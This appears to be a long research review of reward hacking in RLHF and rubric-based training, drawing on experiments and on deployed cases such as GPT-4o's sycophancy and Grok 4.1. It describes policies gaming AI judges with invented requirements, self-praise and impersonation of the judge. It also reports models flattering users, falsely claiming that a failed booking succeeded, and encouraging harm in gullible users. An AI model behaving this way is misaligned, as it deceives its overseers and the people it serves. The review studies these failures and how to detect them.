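The reference judge wrote the rubrics, with a separate set for each request. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only about two points once that judge had been trained on the reference judge's scores. Training on the scores apparently provided most of what the rubrics offered.

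The contrast between non-reasoning and reasoning judges also held when judges compared answers in pairs. Training against a non-reasoning judge that matched the reference judge's choices 90.0% of the time led to severe reward hacking. A reasoning judge matched them 94.8% of the time, and the Llama policy trained on it scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its harder prompts. The policy repeatedly praised its own answer and invented user requirements that the answer happened to meet, rather than relying on refusal. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake the invented requirements for the user's and mark down the other answer for missing them. Without the benchmark's style adjustment, the policy won more than 95% of comparisons on both sets. Training with pairwise judges took roughly six times as long as with pointwise ones, so this experiment was small.

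### When the reference judge has the same weakness

Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. "Effective" here means only that the policy ended with high scores from the reference judge. A judge trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning may also learn its errors. If so, a trick that the policy finds against the trained judge will also work on the reference judge and raise the reference score. A judge trained on scores alone has more errors of its own, and exploiting those errors does not raise the reference score. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but the results of the controls are consistent with it.

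On that reading, the policies in the table differ in whether they exploited one judge or two. The Llama policy with the high reference score was useless for writing essays. Some of the slow gain in the first several hundred steps may have been real improvement, but nobody asked people to compare those earlier answers.

The reference-judge design can therefore understate failure. A falling reference score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because the two judges now disagree about answers they were supposed to agree on. A rising score can mean either that the answers improved or that both judges share a weakness. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2022, writing that their method could not capture any mismatch between the reference labels and what people actually want. Adding GPT-4.1 as a second judge would not have revealed the problem, because the Llama policies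 fooled it too. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the experiment does not show whether a judge from another developer would have detected the problem. Researchers found it by reading the answers, and a few minutes of reading would have been enough.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but it did not change the direction of training in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that, regardless of the penalty, the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although they cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and all the policies showed similar reward hacking. They tested only the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge.

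In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a KL penalty greatly raised final accuracy under a judge. This is compatible with the findings above if the penalty mainly slows or limits the policy's movement. In a run of fixed length, a restrained policy may end near its peak while an unrestrained one goes far past it, so the penalty would produce a much better final model without a better peak.

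A developer could get the same benefit by stopping training when quality peaks, but the training judge's score does not show when that happens because it keeps rising afterward. Finding the peak requires fresh human ratings or another measure that the policy has not learned to exploit.

### Combining reward models and refreshing the data

Developers can also try to correct the reward itself. One approach is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them and then resume training, much as Christiano and colleagues did with Pong. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain becomes

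R = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The added term, β · d · log k, grows more slowly with each round. The second round adds 0.69 · β · d, while the fourth adds only 0.29 · β · d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference. In the first round, the reference score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after three rounds, and all still showed slight over-optimization after four.

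Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best, partly because this provided more data. But reward models trained only on the latest round, with no more data than in the first, also prevented the collapse, so up-to-date examples help even without extra data. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already over-optimized did not recover, even with a better reward model.

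Another approach is to combine several reward models in an ensemble. If three of them score a note 8, 8 and 3, the average is 6.3 and the minimum is 3. When the minimum is the reward, the policy must satisfy all three, so a trick that works on only two earns no extra reward. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. Neither averaging their scores nor averaging their parameters into a single model brought a significant improvement over using the latest model alone. With larger reward models, of 160 million parameters, using either the average or the minimum score gave results close to those of training on all the data. These reward models differed in the policy answers they had learned from, so models that differ in other ways might still bring larger benefits. Like a panel of judges, an ensemble keeps any error that all its members share.

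All of these tests used a reference model in place of people. The new labels in the refreshed data were therefore always consistent, whereas human raters get tired and can be swayed by flattery. Collecting preferences from people would also cost more.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

A developer can give the judge help instead of improving it. In debate training, one copy of the policy writes an answer and another criticizes it before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics, using an answer key to measure accuracy. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, for example, the writer received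 a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it declined with the judge alone. This second result matters more for tasks without an answer key, because developers cannot see when accuracy peaks and need a method that does not lose accuracy if they train past that point.

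Without a critic, the policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not develop the same habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

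The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its criticisms grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, critics began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the writer reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but it added another round of persuasion.

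Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one, and the policy exploited the judge faster. Training with debate was slower than ordinary training, partly because only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions.

It is uncertain whether debate would help with writing. A judge can check a critic's claim that a calculation is wrong more reliably than a claim that a condolence note is cold, and a critic rewarded each time a note loses a vote has reason to call every note cold. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder for a judge to recognize in subjective tasks.

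### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Tests that feed a judge deliberately bad answers show which ones it accepts, but not which ones a policy will learn to produce. A policy can only reinforce an answer that it sometimes writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates, both measured before training:

exposure = answers per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

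Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 1% show a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, the exposure is 2.3 rewarded answers per step. If 4% show another pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is 6.1. The higher exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the second pattern first, although the first is more likely to fool the judge each time it appears.

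The team tested 14 known patterns, such as an answer that is a single punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics in 36 GRPO runs, using seven judges that saw the reference answer. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the most frequent in only 2. Exploitation came sooner when exposure was higher, and it typically began after the policy had collected a few hundred rewards for the pattern.

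Exposure can also explain why a more accurate judge may be more vulnerable. A judge with 97.9% accuracy on a fixed test accepted more of the empty answers than a related judge with 93.3% accuracy. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

Policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges they exploited accepted about a fifth of answers to these problems. A successful trick therefore had few other accepted answers in its group and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the same judges accepted almost two thirds of answers, and the same trick received an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8.

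The predictions are less general than 12 out of 12 suggests. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers contained one of the patterns, and three control runs without added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. To make the patterns more common, Lyu and colleagues added them to the policy's initial training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples. In six further runs they added only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total, and exposure again predicted which one would be exploited first every time. It did not predict later changes in several runs, where a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced the first.

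A developer could try the same audit on writing by counting how often the starting policy uses a stock phrase and measuring how much the phrase raises the judge's score. Nobody has yet shown that this works for graded judgments of style. The method also requires a list of patterns to look for. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 300 steps would have been too few to reveal the invented rules, because the sharp rise in reference scores began only after about 700.

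## What happens when training continues against a rubric

Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking when Liu and colleagues gave them to a judge, and later experiments that score each criterion separately have found it too. Developers had reason to expect a rubric to be harder to exploit than a single overall score. A judge that checks whether a note offers specific help has less room to reward a vague impression of warmth, and anyone can read the criteria and see which of them produced a high score. Many criteria also fit only one prompt, so a stock phrase that satisfies one of them should earn nothing elsewhere.

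Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a common formula for the score. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge decides whether each criterion is true of the answer, and the reward is

R = (weights of desired features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

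ignoring the minus signs. Suppose the rubric for the note to Maria has three criteria: it acknowledges her father's death (5), offers specific help (3) and assumes a religious faith (−2). A note that acknowledges the death, offers to cover her Monday meeting and adds that her father is now with God earns (5 + 3 + 0) / 10, or 0.8. A note that acknowledges the death but contains neither of the other two features earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Three more paragraphs of advice on grief would not lower either score, because no criterion mentions length.

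### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for one run and gpt-oss-120b for another. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different developer. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

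Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel judges reject only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. A credit that only two panel judges reject does not count toward the rate, so the estimate is conservative.

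| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in medicine under GPT-4o-mini, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

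The rate can also rise because genuine improvements run out, so mistakes make up a larger share of what is new. Training with the weak judge helped at first, raising the panel's score for medical answers from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, but the score slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores followed the same pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 and then falling to 0.277. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

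A modest difference in accuracy between the judges had a large effect. On about 3,200 expert labels in each field, GPT-4o-mini scored roughly 3 to 7 points below the panel's members on a standard accuracy measure. The strong judge did about as well as the panel's members, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. Each configuration had only one training run.

### Three recurring mistakes

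Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected and had language models sort them by cause. Three kinds of mistake each accounted for about a third of the credits.

The judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer only partly meets (36%). If a criterion requires a condolence note to acknowledge the death and offer specific help, the judge might accept one that acknowledges the death and ends with "let me know if you need anything".

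The judge gives credit for something the answer only implies (35%). If a criterion requires the note to tell Maria that she need not reply, the judge might accept "take all the time you need".

The judge accepts a related topic in place of the required one (29%). If a criterion requires an offer to take over Maria's client meeting, the judge might accept a remark about how supportive the whole office is.

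The judges' most common specific mistake was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, although the grading instructions required it to meet every part. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should therefore help with either judge, though it would not address the other two kinds of mistake.

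A policy can also claim to have met the criteria when it hasn't. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. To measure how much the claims raised scores, the researchers had the answers regraded, telling the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. By step 600, all eight answers earned full marks in 41% of groups, so GRPO could no longer use the rubric scores to distinguish between answers in those groups.

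### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78%. (The study's table of counts, which excludes ties, gives 82%.)

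The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid a fault carried less than 9%. A rubric writer can easily list the facts and warnings an answer should include, but can't list every way it might mislead or stray from the point. During training, answers met more of the first kind of criteria (up from 28% to 43%) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 52% to 50%). The largest rise, from 26% to 60%, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer.

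Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more of the content criteria, but they also contained more claims and more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to those criteria. The policy apparently made more errors mainly because its answers contained more claims, and the extra material also made the answers less relevant and less concise. These are correlations, and the team did not test the explanation by training a policy on a more balanced rubric.

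In the comparison without a rubric, the judges were instructed to consider conciseness as one of five qualities, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from those instructions. On HealthBench's questions, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. A stronger training judge also reduced the decline outside the rubric. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one.

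A criterion can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) asked language models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question demanded an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for answering "0.0%", which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest answer that declined to give a number scored 36.

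Across 150 such tasks, the rubrics from eleven models rewarded a dishonest answer at least as highly as an honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. These estimates depend heavily on which checker is used to detect dishonesty. For one model's rubrics on 45 difficult tasks, three versions of the checker gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases a policy will exploit, or when. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias so they could observe a policy exploiting it. One judge scored each answer with a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a particular feature, such as a blessing or praise of the answer itself. If the total reward rises while the rubric score stays flat or falls,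 the policy is exploiting the planted bias.

The team trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two sets of prompts, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Its timing depended on how common the feature each bias favored already was in good answers compared with the rest, which the team measured with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers.

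| Planted preference | Prompts | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| A set format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |

This is likely because reinforcing good answers also makes a feature common in them more frequent, so the policy soon receives the bonus often. The format spread most slowly after hacking began. The original model could produce it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

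Hacking also made the model worse at the task. Training on health prompts raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. Some hacked policies scored as well as the original model on Arena-Hard, so a general benchmark might not have revealed the problem.

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training logs without revealing the planted bias. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut that the policy might be using, and searched for the step at which it took hold. The best version of the agent placed that step within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth, the format run. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results do not show how often the agent would raise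 a false alarm. A real judge also has many biases at once, and most are probably less clear-cut than a fixed bonus.

### Changing which criteria count

Many rubrics repeat generic criteria, such as "well organized", across thousands of prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion everywhere by learning to open every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

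Suppose one answer leads its group by meeting one criterion with a weight of 5, and another leads by meeting five criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5, but the first is either 0 or 5, while the second is usually 2 or 3. Dropout thus adds the most noise to answers that rely on one criterion, which should slow the policy in learning to exploit that criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

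They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured the results on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the reference scores were:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
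| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peak in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. It mainly reduced the decline that followed. By step 600, the science score had still fallen 16 points with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

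The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The team ran almost every setting only once, but trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is about the same as the 23.2% without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping them together removes the shared reward half the time, and in the team's reported comparisons this added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither version can add a criterion the rubric lacks.

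### Repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might correctly name Paris but place the city in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

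The repaired rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria instead of adding new ones.

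The team also trained three policies on 2,000 user requests. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a narrow margin. Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 32.4% with the next best rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons. Most of the preference tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and safety, where a confirmed defect is often a plain error.

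Repairing a rubric before training fixes only the defects that an attacker thinks of. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises criteria and their weights during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping the original requirements. This can catch behaviors that appear only after hundreds of steps, but only if a model identifies them as faults.

### Deciding when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal, the self-internalization gap, that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure the probability the policy assigns to each answer with and without the rubric in the prompt. If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

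Answers written with the rubric in view are a useful target because they were good even before training. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could see the criteria, well above any score the policy trained with the weak judge later reached without them. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

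With the weak judge in medicine, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score across three policy sizes, while stopping at the training judge's highest score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The difference is small because the panel's score had not fallen far. The gap also cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

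### From medicine and science to style

Developers can learn little about purely stylistic tasks from the loss of factual accuracy, since a condolence note, for example, contains few claims that could be false. The incentive to add material applies more directly to these tasks. A note that mentions Maria's father, her family, her workload, a shared memory and three kinds of help might satisfy every criterion and still read like a form letter.

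Some evidence suggests that this training harms writing less than medical answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on a sum of separate criteria made clinical answers four times as long and worse on criteria not used in training. In writing and dialogue, two AI judges preferred the trained policy, but they may share a taste that readers don't. Unlike the medical rubrics, the story rubric that Rajendhran and colleagues used gave faults more weight than strengths, though readers still complained of overwrought prose.

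Style may be harder to teach with a rubric. Criteria for style and communication made up 11% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, and the share of these criteria that answers met rose only from 54% to 60%. The early spread of blessings in Wang and colleagues' health run suggests that superficial features are easier to learn.

The exploitation rate would also be less informative for style. Members of the reference panel agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of medical and science criteria, many of which concern whether an answer states a particular fact. Careful readers differ on whether a sentence sounds sincere, so when the panel rejects a credit that the training judge gave, the disagreement could reflect a mistake by the judge or a difference in taste.

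## What developers reported from deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the reward, usually kept a comparison run, and often used other models to measure the result. A company that releases a chatbot sees how millions of people respond to it, far more than in any experiment, but it seldom has a second model that differs only in its reward. An update usually changes several things at once, so the company has to work out afterward which of them changed the model's behavior. The company also decides what to publish, and it has more reason to explain a fault that users have noticed than one they haven't. Its account can therefore show that a problem occurred in a real product, but not how common such problems are. Its explanation of the cause is an informed opinion unless the company also reports a test.

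OpenAI and xAI have published enough about three cases from 2025 and 2026 to compare them.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users quickly complained that the model flattered them. OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

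OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

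A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The primary reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from user ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight on user ratings could therefore pass separate tests and still reverse the ranking when combined. OpenAI has not published its weights or a comparison run without the new reward, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

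Most of the checks before release looked good, including OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a policy trained on those ratings will also do well on a test that counts them. The test therefore shared a weakness with the reward, much as a reference judge can share a training judge's errors.

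Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Sharma and colleagues had published one in 2023. OpenAI released the update because of the A/B results and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported details that OpenAI's posts left out. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version each day. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the team never entered its concern in the formal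 test results, but someone who read only OpenAI's post would underestimate how clear the warning was.

OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its posts, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was the version from late March, one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

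OpenAI then promised to treat behavior such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release checks, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. In its first post, it also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. That may help, but long-term satisfaction is not necessarily a better signal, because people who enjoy flattery may also keep returning for it.

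### A controlled test with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a policy learns when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are its main reward. The researchers used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of preference pairs. The policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talked with simulated users, and a language model generated their ratings. They trained the policy on the most positively and negatively rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated policy, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

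The policy had already gone through safety training, but it learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views. In a booking task, the tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the policy mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

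In those runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into two groups. Users in one group could be won over by harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Users in the other group rated such encouragement badly, and their descriptions suggested independence. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior with them and give everyone else appropriate advice, because treating the groups differently earned the highest total reward. It learned this even without being told that the users in the first group were gullible.

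Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Even when every user rewarded harmful behavior, training often had no effect on scores in Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. When only 2% of users rewarded it in therapy conversations, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

Two safeguards helped only in part. The team mixed ordinary safety data into training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations. It did improve the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen progress. Before each round of training, the team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about success, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether the weather suited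 the trip. GPT-4o-mini did not filter out this subtler behavior, which still earned good ratings.

The experiment partly supports OpenAI's explanation because it shows that user ratings alone can teach a model to please people at their expense. It can't show how much the new reward contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. Prompts made many of the simulated users reward bad behavior, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. Unlike GPT-4o, their model was also trained without a primary reward to counteract the ratings. GPT-4o's flattery was widespread enough for users to notice within days. If it had appeared only with a small group, as in the 2% experiment, A/B test averages would have been even less likely to reveal it.

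### Grok 4.1

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1, a chatbot model trained for style, personality and helpfulness. According to the announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI used reasoning models as reward models to score answers for these qualities at scale. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a developer using AI judges to train a deployed model's style.

From November 1 to 14, xAI gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users without announcing them, and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on the usual Elo scale. xAI did not report the number of comparisons or how it counted ties. Grok 4.1's Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, also took first place on LMArena's public leaderboard of blind human votes, where Grok 4 had ranked 33rd.

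On the day of the announcement, xAI also published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which contains less favorable results. The baseline figures for Grok 4 come from its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy test comes from Sharma and colleagues. A user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate, and the score reflects how far the model follows the suggestion. The dishonesty score comes from MASK, which uses 1,000 questions to pressure a model to lie and compares its answers with those it gives without the pressure. With that many questions, chance could explain the three-point rise for the Non-Thinking version, but less easily the six-point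 rise for the Thinking version. Sycophancy rose much more, to about three times the earlier score.

These documents do not isolate the judges' reward as the cause. xAI published no version of Grok 4.1 trained without it, and reinforcement learning for both Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 combined human feedback, verifiable rewards and grading by models. xAI also changed its safeguards against sycophancy, so part of the difference between the two models could come from replacing one safeguard with a weaker one. For Grok 4, it relied mainly on instructions in the system prompt, which it said reduced sycophancy. For Grok 4.1, it says it trained the model to be less sycophantic and that this worked, but it gives no figure from before that training.

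The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that pursuing emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. This is a guess, but an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited in the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), makes it plausible. They fine-tuned five models to be warmer, and the models made more factual errors and affirmed more false beliefs. If a judge rewards warmth, a policy may become more agreeable even if the judge never rewards agreement directly.

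The next release shows that a judge's reward can also help reduce sycophancy. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that xAI had a language model rate how serious any undesirable behavior was during training and lowered the reward accordingly. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions in 2% of cases, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1 and 4% for Grok 4. On the test with wrong suggestions, Grok 4.20 scored 0.04 in its single-agent mode.

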